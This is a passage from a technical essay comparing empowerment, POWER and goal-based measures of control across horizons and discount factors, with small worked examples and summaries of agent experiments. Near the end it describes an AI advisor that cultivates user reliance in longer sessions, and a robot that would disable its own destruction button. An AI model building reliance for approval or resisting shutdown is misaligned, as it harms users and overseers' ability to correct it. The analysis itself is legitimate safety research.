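| Fuse, full state | 0.497 | 0.409 | 0.052 | 0.0053 |
| Fuse with rooms, full state | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0.266 | 0.028 |
| Fork | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Discounting replaces the sudden drop at step 11 with a gradual change. As γ approaches 1, the fork's score approaches one bit and both fuses' scores approach zero. With the simple sensor, the fuse's score rises to a peak of about 0.44 bits near γ = 0.73 and then falls, because a smaller γ puts too many readings at step 0 and a larger one puts too many after the fuse has run out.

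At discount factors (γ) below about 0.957, the agent in the doomed building still wrongly outscores the agent in the fork. At γ = 0.957, the random horizon averages 22 steps, whereas with a fixed horizon the ranking reversed at step 11. The average has to be longer because the random horizon is often short. Even at γ = 0.957, it is 10 steps or fewer about 38% of the time.

The difference is larger for an agent whose survival is uncertain. Let L again be the longest average life the agent can achieve. The chance that it is alive when the clock rings is 1 − γ times the discounted number of steps it lives, so it is at most (1 − γ)L. With this chance in place of qₙ, the earlier bound for worlds with one end applies to the discounted score, which must therefore go to zero as γ approaches 1. But this chance falls only in proportion to 1 − γ, while the chance of surviving to a fixed horizon *n*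 falls geometrically with *n*. In the cautious-or-reckless world with survival probability 0.9, empowerment dropped below 0.01 bits at a horizon of 38 steps. The discounted score drops below that level only when the reading comes after roughly 300 steps on average.

Discounting has the advantage of always giving some weight to late choices. Suppose the passenger in the sealed train has a lasting choice between two exits that takes effect at minute 20. With one step per minute, the passenger scores 0.9²⁰, or 0.12 bits, at γ = 0.9, compared with zero at a horizon of ten steps.

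Reading at a random time also removes the alternation between odd and even horizons. In a finite world, the share of time an agent spends in each state under a fixed rule converges as γ approaches 1, and there are only finitely many deterministic rules, so the discounted score always has a limit. In the hub with two side rooms, the limit is half a bit from every room, the same as the average over a full cycle. The limit still can't be used to rank positions in a connected maze, because the agent can reach the same long-run shares from all of them.

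### Adding up the horizons

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* defines "discounted empowerment" as a sum of *n*-step capacities up to a total length H, with a discount factor λ that gives longer horizons less weight. Together, λ and H still determine how far ahead the score reaches, although the paper presents the sum as removing the need to find a horizon suited to the environment. The sum probably does help an agent whose surroundings matter at several time scales.

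In the fuse example, the choice of H alone can decide the comparison. If H is ten or less, the plain fuse and the fork have the same score at every horizon in the sum, so they tie for every λ. The building with seven rooms has three bits at each of the first ten horizons, which keeps it ahead of the fork for any λ below about 0.96, however large H is. With λ = 1, which the definition allows, the building's total stops growing at 30 bits, and the fork overtakes it once H exceeds 30.

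A sum of capacities also gives a higher value than a single reading at a random time, because each term in the sum can use the best action probabilities for its own horizon and the calculation assumes that the observer knows the time. An observer who doesn't know the time and finds the fuse ended can't tell whether the agent let go or the fuse had already run out. At γ = 0.9, with the same weights on each step, the fuse scores 0.586 bits as a sum and 0.409 bits as a single reading of the full state.

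Ji and colleagues also give a variant that comes closer to measuring lasting effects. The agent draws a new skill at random whenever the clock rings and carries on from where it is. The score is the information that the *first* skill carries about the state after a random number of rings. A separate discount factor β controls that number, so both γ and β have to be chosen. This resembles the early-action score, except that the switch from free choice to a random rule comes at an unpredictable time. As β approaches 1, the fuse's score goes to zero, while the fork keeps about 0.71 bits at γ = 0.9 if the agent chooses evenly. The fork's loss comes from runs in which the clock rings before the first skill has had any effect. The same grids still have their high scores at the openings.

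### POWER: how well could the agent do on average?

Turner and colleagues leave information out of the definition altogether. They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, represent a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state, and ask how well the agent could do on average if someone drew the reward function at random. Their measure, written POWER, is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

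Here R is the reward function and V* is the *optimal value*, the largest expected discounted total reward the agent could earn starting from *s*. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average. If the clock can't ring before step 1, POWER is the expected reward when it rings, for an agent that knows the rewards and acts optimally.

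Let the rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent with no influence gets ½ on average. In the fork, the agent goes to whichever of the two permanent states has the higher reward, and the expected maximum of two uniform draws is ⅔. POWER is therefore ⅔ at every discount factor.

For the fuse, suppose there is one reward for being alive and another for having ended. The agent holds on as long as it can if the reward for being alive is higher, and lets go at once otherwise. The reward for being alive is higher by ⅙ on average, counting the cases where it is lower as zero, and holding on gives this advantage a weight of 1 − γ¹⁰. So POWER is ½ + (1 − γ¹⁰)/6. With seven rooms, each with its own reward, the agent waits in the best room, and the ⅙ becomes 7/18.

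| POWER at discount factor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.516 | 1/2 |
| Fuse with rooms | 0.889 | 0.753 | 0.537 | 1/2 |
| Fork | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2/3 |

In the limit as γ approaches 1, the doomed agents have exactly as much POWER as one that has already ended. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER varies continuously with γ up to 1, so the limit always exists, and a strict ranking at the limit also holds for every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the world. Here the building has more POWER than the fork until γ reaches about 0.946, close to the 0.957 for empowerment.

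POWER treats the share of time the agent spends in each state as the outcome. When γ is near 0, nearly all the weight is on the next step. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that for such γ, in a deterministic world, the actions that gain the most POWER are those leading to states with the most possible successors. At γ = 1, only long-run shares matter, so states the agent merely passes through don't count.

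The limit as γ approaches 1, in which the fuse has no effect, also weakens Turner and colleagues' own case against empowerment. Their states s₃ and s₄ still tie under geometric-time empowerment, with γ bits each, because a single reading can find the agent in the black state or the red one, but not both. At γ = ½, POWER is about 0.617 for s₃ and 0.667 for s₄. This difference disappears as γ approaches 1, because it comes entirely from a state the agent visits once.

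A discount factor near 1 also makes the POWER of neighbouring states almost equal. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. Neighbouring cells in a maze therefore differ by no more than 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The thesis adds that at γ = 1, wherever the agent can stay put, no action gains more POWER than staying, so POWER does not help the agent find the best-connected part of a maze.

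POWER also depends on which ends the description of the world treats as different. If the description includes which of seven rooms the dead agent lies in, and each room has its own reward, the doomed agent's limit rises from ½ to ⅞, the expected maximum of seven draws, which is higher than the fork's limit. The result depends on the distribution of rewards as well. Turner and colleagues point out that a reward function that gives reward only in the terminal state gives that state the most POWER. Their theorems therefore compare how often each state has more POWER across all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

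Ji and colleagues prove that when rewards are drawn from a normal distribution whose spread grows with the number of states, the average reward from the best skill is at least a constant times the information the skills transmit. This is only a lower bound, so more empowerment doesn't always bring more reward. In their counterexample, one agent chooses between two destinations and always arrives, which gives one bit if we leave out the starting state. Another aims for one of three and succeeds 23 times in 30, which gives 0.57 bits. The second agent earns more on average under the normally distributed rewards. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the first agent earns slightly more, 0.667 against 0.663.

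### Goals reached at any time

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also start from goals, but a goal for them is a set of states that the person might want to reach. They object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. For each goal *g*, they define a capability C, which is 1 if the current state is already in *g*. Otherwise, it is the discount factor γₕ times the expected capability at the next step, and it is zero if the run has ended elsewhere. Individual power adds up the capabilities:

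$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2. It favours reliable control, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. Without discounting, someone who can reach any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits.

A capability is a discounted probability of ever reaching the goal. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) describes a discounted problem of this kind as reaching a target before extinction and before an independent random clock rings. Geometric-time empowerment depends on where the agent is when the clock rings, whereas a capability only requires the agent to have reached the goal at some point before then, even if it left again or died on the next step.

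A goal therefore counts in full even if the agent attains it only briefly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow γₕ = 1, which makes a capability the probability of reaching the goal. Suppose the burning building has seven goals, each of which is to stand in a different room at some step after the first action, and the fork has two goals, one for each permanent state. The agent in the building can reach any of its goals with certainty and scores log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The agent in the fork scores one bit. The length of the fuse doesn't affect the calculation, provided it lasts at least one step.

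Discounting makes no difference to this comparison. Every goal in both worlds is one step away, so each capability is γₕ, and both scores fall by the same amount. With γₕ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, they are 2.50 and 0.70 bits. The gap is 1.81 bits at every discount factor, because γₕ lowers a score according to how long it takes to reach a goal, not how long the result lasts. Heitzig and Potham require that a common delay to all goals never changes a ranking, which is sensible if reaching the goal is what matters.

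Even an agent with no choices can score well. A passenger on a conveyor belt that passes through seven rooms will reach every room, whichever one is their goal, so their undiscounted score is again 2.81 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by counting a goal only if it is the first one the agent reaches. The passenger's score then falls to zero. The agent in the building keeps its 2.81 bits because it can choose which room to enter first.

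The measure can be no better than its list of goals, and with different lists it gives nearly every answer reached so far. The scores in the table are undiscounted.

| What counts as a goal | Fuse with rooms | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Each room, or each final state of the fork, at any time | 2.81 | 1 |
| Every state, at any time | 3 | 1.58 |
| Every state, at step 10 exactly | 3 | 1 |
| Every state, at step 11 exactly | 0 | 1 |
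| Final states only | 0 | 1 |

The second row follows Heitzig and Potham's rule that every state must belong to some goal, so the ended state and the starting state also count as goals. They also require γₕ to be below 1, on the grounds that goals can lose relevance over time.

The rows with a set step come from an earlier version of the idea. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) required that no state in a goal be reachable from another state in the same goal, as with final states or states at one particular time. "Being in the kitchen at step 10" meets this requirement, but "being in the kitchen at some point" does not, because the agent can be in the kitchen at one step and again at the next. In a deterministic world, though, a list of all such goals for step *n* gives exactly log₂ |Rₙ(s)|, the ordinary *n*-step empowerment,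 and the definition of a goal again includes the horizon.

A list of goals can correct an error that neither a longer horizon nor a larger γ removes. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' robot example, the seven useless switches add nothing to individual power, while unblocking the four goals gives two bits.

Counting only final states ranks the fork above the building without using a horizon or a discount factor. This works because it assumes that nothing before the end matters, and it requires knowing which states are final. A maze that never ends has no final states, so there are no goals to count.

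## What have experiments with agents that can die shown?

The comparisons so far come from arithmetic on small worlds, but researchers have also simulated agents that seek high empowerment in worlds where they can die. In most of these experiments, the agent picks the action that leads to the state with the highest *n*-step score. A dead agent scores zero, so the agent should avoid any death that falls within its horizon.

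| World | Steps ahead | What counts as death | Can the agent avoid death for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and lava | 15 | Being next to lava | Yes |
| Maze with ghosts | 1 to 8 | Capture by a ghost | No player did |
| Four rooms with food | 5 | Running out of energy | Yes |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 3, each lasting ten time steps | Tilting past 36 degrees or reaching the end of the track | Yes |
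| Grid with two unreliable food sources | 5 | Running out of energy | No |

### Lava that the agent can escape

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, built a three-dimensional world of blocks that resembles the computer game Minecraft. The agent has twelve actions, which let it walk, pick up and place blocks, or do nothing. There are about 15 million billion possible sequences of 15 actions, so they sampled 1,000 at random and counted the different locations where the agent ended up. An agent next to lava dies and can't move again.

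In one experiment, a stream of lava cut the world in two and the agent started on the smaller side. It typically picked up a block of earth, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side within 50 turns. In another, lava spread from a corner and could cover the surface. Most often, the agent put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. Some agents dug a hole, sealed it above them and carved out tunnels, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

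This is evidence for the aversion to dying that the same three authors expected in 2013. But islands, sealed tunnels and dams can keep an agent alive indefinitely, so the experiment doesn't show how agents behave when they can only delay their death.

The horizon affected when the agents reacted. The lava spreads once every five turns, so a 15-step calculation covers only three spreads. The lava had little influence on what the agents did until it cut short many of the sampled sequences. They still had time to build a shelter, but a danger that required earlier preparation could have killed them.

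Counting locations also gives some credit for fatal moves, because a sequence that kills the agent still adds the place where it died, like the seven resting places earlier. Similarly, in a world without lava, an agent that couldn't climb stayed on the surface, but its score included holes that it could dig and never leave. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called *sustainable empowerment*, which counts only states from which the agent can return. It would remove the credit for holes and fatal places, and also for the fork, since neither of the fork's permanent states allows a return.

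Sampling also changes the score. If a random sequence reaches a state with probability p, 1,000 samples find that state with probability 1 − (1 − p)^1000. In the plain fuse, only one of the 1,024 ten-step sequences survives, so the samples miss it 38% of the time, and the estimate is then zero instead of one bit. With a longer fuse and a 15-step horizon, they miss it 97% of the time. Sampled estimates therefore put little weight on survival that requires the right action at every step, although the true score counts it fully.

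### When capture is just another outcome

In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv came closest to testing how an agent's horizon affects its survival. They simplified the arcade game Pac-Man to a maze with nothing to collect, in which three ghosts hunt the player. Each game lasts until a ghost catches the player. For each horizon, they averaged the number of steps the player survived over 100 games from each of three starting positions.

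Their method, *soft-horizon empowerment*, splits the horizon into two parts. The player chooses a sequence of *n* actions, and the calculation also covers what could happen in the *m* steps after it.

1. Calculate the empowerment over all n + m steps, along with the probabilities of action sequences that achieve it.
2. Work out how many bits each full sequence contributes to that total.
3. Add up the contributions of all the sequences that begin with the same *n* actions, and choose the opening with the largest sum.

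Anthony and colleagues tried values of *n* from 1 to 4 and values of *m* from 0 to 4. With *m* = 0, raising *n* did not lengthen survival, and the player didn't try to avoid the ghosts. Adding one step of *m* helped, and each further step helped more. The player needed a combined horizon of three or four steps to survive for long.

The plain fuse shows why *m* makes such a difference. When n = 1 and m = 0, holding on leads to one endpoint and letting go leads to the other, so each contributes half a bit and the choice is a tie. The ended state counts as much as the living one because the calculation depends only on whether an action leads to a distinct state. When m = 1, holding on contributes two thirds of a bit and letting go one third, because the agent can be alive at step 2 only if it holds on at step 1, and holding on also begins one of the three sequences that end the run.

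Anthony and colleagues describe m = 0 as equivalent to standard empowerment. The score is the same, but Salge and colleagues use it differently: their agent calculates the score of the state *after* each action. With that method, the agent in the fuse holds on even at a horizon of one step. The failure at m = 0 therefore comes from choosing sequences by their contribution to the present score, and doesn't show that every empowerment-seeking agent with a short horizon will walk into a ghost.

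The soft horizon is still limited, because it lets the agent take account of what it can do after its chosen actions for only *m* steps. Once *n* + *m* extends past the end of the fuse, all the contributions are zero and the agent has no reason to stay alive until then.

Another part of the method resembles the early-action score. To group openings into strategies, Anthony and colleagues use a channel from the first *n* actions to the state at step *n* + *m*, assuming that the agent acts at random in between. They use this channel to find openings with similar futures, not to measure lasting control. In the maze, they put all openings in a single group, so the grouping did not affect the survival results.

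They also tested the method on puzzles like those in the game Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them. The player can't die, but a careless push can trap a box permanently. In one puzzle, a box blocks a doorway and the player chooses four actions. With m = 3, the player nearly always either cleared the doorway or pushed the box into it. With m = 5, in 92.7% of results it stood next to the box without moving it. It could still push the box either way and could reach 38 states, compared with 31 after clearing the doorway. Looking two steps further ahead thus changed which choice seemed to keep more options open.

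In a harder puzzle, only 13 of the 268 million possible 14-step sequences fully retrieve a box. The player selected four sequences per run, and in 35 of 100 runs these included ways to retrieve all three boxes. A search guided by empowerment can evidently find rare sequences that avoid a permanent loss, at least when the loss falls within the horizon.

### Food within reach and out of reach

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, tested an agent that has to eat. Their world has four connected rooms, each with 25 cells and food in one corner. The agent can store 100 units of energy, loses one at every step and dies at zero. An agent that maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach many cells, and the food, which it sought when its energy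 was low.

Five steps were enough for this because the agent can move diagonally, so it is never more than four moves from the food in its room. Starvation can affect a five-step score only once the agent has five or fewer units of energy, and at that point it can still reach the food in time. If the food were ten moves away, the agent could starve before any five-step calculation included a meal.

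The same paper tested empowerment on a cart that has to keep a pole from falling. The agent looked three actions ahead and held each action for ten time steps, for a total of 0.6 seconds of simulated time. It kept the pole close to upright, an unstable position in which different small pushes lead to very different results. That position is also far from the 36-degree angle at which the agent dies, so the experiment can't show whether the agent preferred staying alive or preferred unstable positions. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) had already reported a preference for unstable positions.

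*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which food is unreliable. The world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of becoming empty and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. It can store up to 30 units of energy, gains 15 from each meal, and dies at zero.

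Death in this world is unavoidable, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Whatever the agent does, there is always some chance that both sources will be empty for the next 30 steps, long enough to starve it from any level of energy. In a finite world, the agent must therefore starve eventually, for the same reason that survival fell geometrically.

An agent can survive for a long time before it dies. The paper gives lifespans for agents that follow *active inference*, a theory in which an agent seeks preferred states and tries to reduce its uncertainty. They lived 539 steps on average at the most exploratory setting and 4,883 at the most cautious. A five-step horizon is about a thousandth of the longer lifespan. Detecting that such a long-lived agent will eventually die would take a horizon of thousands of steps.

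The agent that maximised five-step empowerment went to one food source and stayed near it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this to the short horizon. The sources are eight moves apart, so an agent at one can't reach the other in five steps. They note that a ten-step horizon would include the other source, but they didn't run that version because it would take too much computation.

Their explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The cautious active-inference agents also stayed at one source, even though they planned about a hundred steps ahead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote themselves suggest that an agent has more control near food. Running the same agent with a ten-step horizon would show how much of the behaviour comes from the horizon's length.

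### A rival that also rewards delay

Both of these papers favour a different motive, the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. It maximises

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\right)\right]$$

The first entropy, weighted by α, measures how unpredictably the agent chooses its action in each state, and the second, weighted by β, measures how uncertain the next state is after that action. The researchers set β to zero in their comparisons with empowerment, so only the variety of actions counted.

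In the grid with unreliable food, an agent that followed this principle travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active-inference agent with a similar lifespan. On the cart, an agent that followed it swung the pole from side to side instead of holding it upright. But the comparison with empowerment is uneven, because a discount factor of 0.99 lets the agent look about a hundred steps ahead, while the empowerment agent in the grid looked five ahead.

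The principle gives credit for postponing an unavoidable end. Suppose an agent has *m* actions at every step and the run ends after *T* steps whatever it does. The agent does best by choosing evenly, and its value in bits is

$$V = \log_2 m \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With two actions and γ = 0.99, this gives 9.6 bits for a life of ten steps and 18.2 bits for twenty. Each extra step raises the value, even though the agent cannot influence when or how the run ends.

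In the plain fuse, the agent can also let go, which leads to an ended state with a value of zero. If it can still hold on *r* times, the value follows the recursion

$$V_r = \log_2\left(1 + 2^{\gamma V_{r-1}}\right), \qquad V_0 = 1$$

The 1 inside the logarithm comes from letting go, and the other term comes from holding on. V₀ is one bit because the agent still has two actions at its last step, even though both lead to the end.

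| Value in bits at γ = 0.99 | Fuse of 10 steps | Fuse of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One living state | 3.44 | 4.11 |
| Seven rooms | 29.6 | 53.6 |

The fork is worth one bit if its permanent states allow only one action, so this measure ranks both doomed agents above it. Although the measure rewards a longer life, the agent doesn't always protect its own. In the plain ten-step fuse, the agent lets go at the first step about 9% of the time, because letting go is part of the variety it seeks.

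These values depend on how many actions the designer allows after death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a dead agent only one action, staying as it is, so its choices have no entropy. If it could keep pressing two buttons that did nothing, each press would add at most one bit. At γ = 0.99, the fuse and the fork would then both be worth 100 bits, and the agent would have no reason to stay alive. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues on similar grounds that an agent's drive to survive under this principle depends on a constraint implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states.

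Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a version of their score that measures how evenly the agent chooses among its available actions. By this measure, a dead agent with one action does as well as a living one with nine, and their agent died very quickly. Empowerment doesn't depend on how many actions a dead agent has, because actions that change nothing add nothing to the score.

### Varying the horizon where death is certain

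These experiments test how agents behave, not whether the score measures their control correctly. An agent can behave sensibly even if its score is misleading. For example, the agent in the plain fuse holds on, though it scores the same as the agent in the fork. The score can keep an agent alive as long as it is lower for death than for life, even if it doesn't distinguish control that lasts from control that expires.

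For each experiment, Jung and colleagues informally looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. That is a reasonable way to build a controller, but it means the controller's success isn't independent evidence that the horizon was long enough to measure control.

No published experiment appears to compare empowerment scores across horizons in a world where death is unavoidable. The Pac-Man study varied the horizon *n*, and every game ended in capture, but it reported survival times rather than how empowerment scores changed. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a world where death is unavoidable but computed empowerment at only one horizon. Other studies that vary the horizon, such as those by Klyubin and colleagues in mazes and Ji and colleagues in grids with a doorway, involve no death.

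A direct test could give an agent a choice between two doors, one leading to the doomed building with seven rooms and the other to the fork. The agent would enter the door that leads to the higher *n*-step score, and the experimenter would repeat the choice for horizons from one step to well beyond the longest time the agent could survive in the building.

With exact scores, the earlier arithmetic is enough to predict that the agent should switch from the building to the fork at the horizon where their ranking reverses. If each step in the building has a 0.001 probability of killing the agent, that horizon is far longer than any used in these experiments.

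In any large world, the agent would have to estimate its scores, and it's uncertain what would happen then. Sampling probably wouldn't correct the mistake. In the building with the ten-step fuse, about a quarter of random ten-step sequences keep the agent alive, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly reach all seven rooms as well as the ended state. The estimate would be the full 3 bits, and the agent would still choose the building. An agent that learns how its world works from experience might do worse, because it may never have seen the fuse run out.

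The experimenter should record the agent's scores as well as its choices, and split each score into the parts that come from timing, position while alive and which end the agent reaches. Otherwise an agent could seem to pass when it picked the fork for the wrong reason, such as a poor estimate of the number of rooms. It would also help to run the grid with unreliable food at several horizons above and below eight steps, the distance between the sources. If the agent began to visit both sources but its score still barely reflected its eventual starvation, that horizon would be long enough to improve its behaviour but too short to measure its lasting control.

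## Is postponing a form of control, and which horizon should be reported?

Whether the agent in the fuse deserves credit for postponing the outcome depends on what one means by control, so no experiment can settle it. There is a case for giving it some credit. A doctor who gives a patient ten more years has only postponed a death, but few people would call that doctor powerless.

### Reasons to credit delay

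Every mortal agent can only postpone its death, so a measure that looks far enough ahead seems bound to give every such agent zero. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) run into this problem in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, where they define an agent's *integrity* as the extent to which it avoids terminal states. An agent loses its integrity once nothing it does can keep it out of such a state. Taken literally, this means that no animal has ever had integrity. They avoid this conclusion by setting aside ageing and other constraints outside the agent's control. They also define *health* as the chance of keeping one's integrity over some time horizon. For the fuse, the result then depends on whether the burning counts as a kind of ageing. If it does, an agent that holds on is in perfect health; otherwise, the agent had lost its integrity before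 its first step.

The argument from mortality is weaker than it seems, because a score at a long horizon is zero only if all the agent's choices lead to the same final state, and people's choices affect what they leave behind. Someone who signs a will the day before they die decides who owns the house for years afterwards. Similarly, the agent in the building with two exits can't keep its run going for ever, but its score never falls below one bit.

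It is harder to dismiss the idea that the time before the end is what matters. If each step alive is worth 1 and the ended state is worth nothing, holding on is worth ten and letting go is worth nothing, so it would be odd to say that the agent's choice made no difference. But *n*-step empowerment is a poor measure of this difference. At a horizon of five steps, a fuse of ten steps and a fuse of a million steps both score one bit. Anyone who values the extra time will want to know how many steps it lasts.

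Delay also gives others time to act. Suppose that each time the agent holds on, a rescuer has a 0.1 chance of arriving and moving it to a safe place for good. An agent that lets go at once has no chance of rescue, and one that always holds on has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. From step 11 on, the channel from the agent's actions to its state is a Z-channel with q = 0.65, so its empowerment is 0.455 bits instead of zero. Up to step 10, empowerment is one bit with or without the rescuer. The possibility of rescue therefore affects empowerment only at horizons of 11 steps or more, and only if the model of the world includes the rescuer.

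### When and which

One objection is that a score that rates postponing an outcome the same as choosing between outcomes can't show who decides what happens. The objection is clearest when two agents share a world. Suppose a person can delay handing a company to an AI system for up to ten steps, after which the handover happens anyway. The AI system then chooses between two permanent ways of running the company. If the person holds out for as long as possible, the person has one bit of empowerment at a horizon of ten steps and the AI system has none. At eleven steps, the person has none and the AI system has one bit. Both pairs of scores are correct, because the person controls when the handover happens and the AI system controls which arrangement follows.

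One can measure control over when a permanent outcome occurs separately from control over which one occurs. The first is the number of steps by which the agent can delay a permanent outcome, and the second is the agent's capacity, in bits, to choose among the possible permanent outcomes.

| World | Steps of delay | Choice among ends (bits) | Empowerment at 10 steps | Empowerment at 11 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
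| Fuse | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuse with seven rooms | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Seven rooms and two exits | 10 | 1 | 3.17 | 1 |
| Fork | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ten-step score mixes both kinds of control with the freedom to walk about. There is no general rule for how many steps are worth one bit. For example, a patient would probably rather have ten more years than a choice between two burial plots, but might give up a few days to decide who brings up their children.

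A person who controls when a handover happens can sometimes also control which arrangement follows. If the AI system would choose the first arrangement after an early handover and the second after a late one, the person's timing decides the arrangement, and the person keeps one bit of empowerment at every later horizon. The same holds if the person can bargain by offering to hand over early. In such cases the delay has a lasting effect, so empowerment measured over a long horizon includes it.

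The distinction also answers part of the complaint by Turner and colleagues that the choice of horizon is arbitrary. If help will arrive at step 8, the agent needs to be alive then, so the right horizon is eight steps. If the question is which arrangement becomes permanent, any horizon of eleven steps or more gives the same answer. The choice is arbitrary when someone wants a single number without having said what it is for. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run does best by moving towards larger sets of possible terminal states. Their theorem is therefore about which arrangement becomes permanent. In the fuse, such an agent would be indifferent, because ten steps can't change an endless average.

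### Judging AI systems and the people around them

Researchers have applied empowerment to the power of AI systems and to the power that people keep around those systems. Turner and colleagues cite work on games in which a system that minimised a human player's empowerment became an adversary, and other work in which systems that maximised it were helpful. Both uses depend on the horizon. An assistant that maximised a person's ten-step empowerment would put them in the doomed building, where the score is three bits, instead of letting them choose in the fork, where it is one bit.

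*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI system that can act only by giving advice. Some fraction of a person's behaviour follows the advice, and that fraction can grow as the person comes to rely on the advice. Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting and checks several measures against them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Verdict on empowerment |
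|---|---|---|
| No prior | The measure needs no assumption about which goals are likely | Passes |
| Steering, not luck | It tracks the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the outcomes are | Passes |
| Calibration | It is zero if the advice has no effect, and matches a direct agent's power if the person always complies | None stated |
| Fit with a measure of loss | It supports an index of how much less the person attains than they could have attained at the start | Fails |

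Empowerment fails the fourth and last requirement because it has no link to reward. Nobody can tell from a drop of two bits what a person can still attain by their own standards. Oberman keeps it only as a "sanity check". Empowerment would probably meet the third requirement, since advice that has no effect makes a channel with zero capacity. Failing the fourth matters less to designers who don't know what the person wants, because they can't calculate Oberman's own index of loss without the person's utility function.

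None of the four requirements concerns how long a difference lasts. At a horizon of ten steps, the agent in the fuse can make outcomes differ just as well as the agent in the fork can. A measure can therefore meet the second requirement and still fail to distinguish the fuse from the fork.

The confusion matters because some safeguards only delay a bad outcome. In one of Oberman's examples, a person is in a good state worth 1 per step, and an advisor keeps steering them towards a bad state that is worth nothing and impossible to leave. A cap limits the advisor's influence, so that the person follows the advice with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 1%, the person has a 37% chance of still being in the good state after 100 steps and a 0.7% chance after 500.

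How large this loss looks depends on how it is measured. With a discount factor of 0.9, a future spent in the good state is worth 10. The expected loss measured from the day of deployment is only 0.83, because most of the loss comes late and the discount shrinks it. Oberman's index compares what the person could attain at the start with what they can attain now. On that measure the loss reaches 9.93 by step 500, so the cap has postponed the loss but not prevented it.

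Oberman's person has only one action, so their empowerment is zero throughout. Suppose they can also give in and move to the bad state at once. This is the cautious-or-reckless world with a survival probability of 0.99 per step. The advisor can recommend either state, and its score comes from the same formula with the probabilities reversed. The table gives the person's score against an advisor that always recommends the bad state, and the advisor's score against a person who never gives in.

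| Horizon | 1 | 10 | 69 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of still being in the good state | 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0.0066 |
| Person's empowerment (bits) | 0.960 | 0.770 | 0.322 | 0.222 | 0.003 |
| Advisor's empowerment (bits) | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.322 | 0.438 | 0.972 |

At a horizon of ten steps, the person appears to have about fifteen times as much control as the advisor. Their scores are equal at about 69 steps, and by 500 the advisor has nearly all the control. Someone who monitored only short horizons would conclude that the person was secure and the advisor harmless.

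The length of a session can also change what a system does. Oberman works out a case in which an advisor's reward is the user's approval, and the advisor can give up a little approval now to make the user rely on it more later. If a memory wipe resets reliance to zero every 15 rounds, the advisor gets the most reward by never building reliance, but if the wipe comes every 16 rounds, it gets more by building some. A safety test that uses short sessions is therefore weak evidence about how a system with the same reward would behave in long ones.

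Delay is more valuable when it keeps a choice open. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that will carry out one of two commands, after which the person can't change their mind. The person gives the wrong command 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, their formula gives the person a 0.891 discounted probability of getting what they wanted, at a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot first asks for one confirmation and starts again when it doesn't get it, the figure rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, to 0.958. The delay helps because the person still decides between the two commands at the end of it, whereas the fuse leaves nothing to decide.

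In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analyse, their robot would let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. They leave open whether this is undesirable. A person who can only pause the robot has some control over when it acts but can no longer choose whether to keep it.

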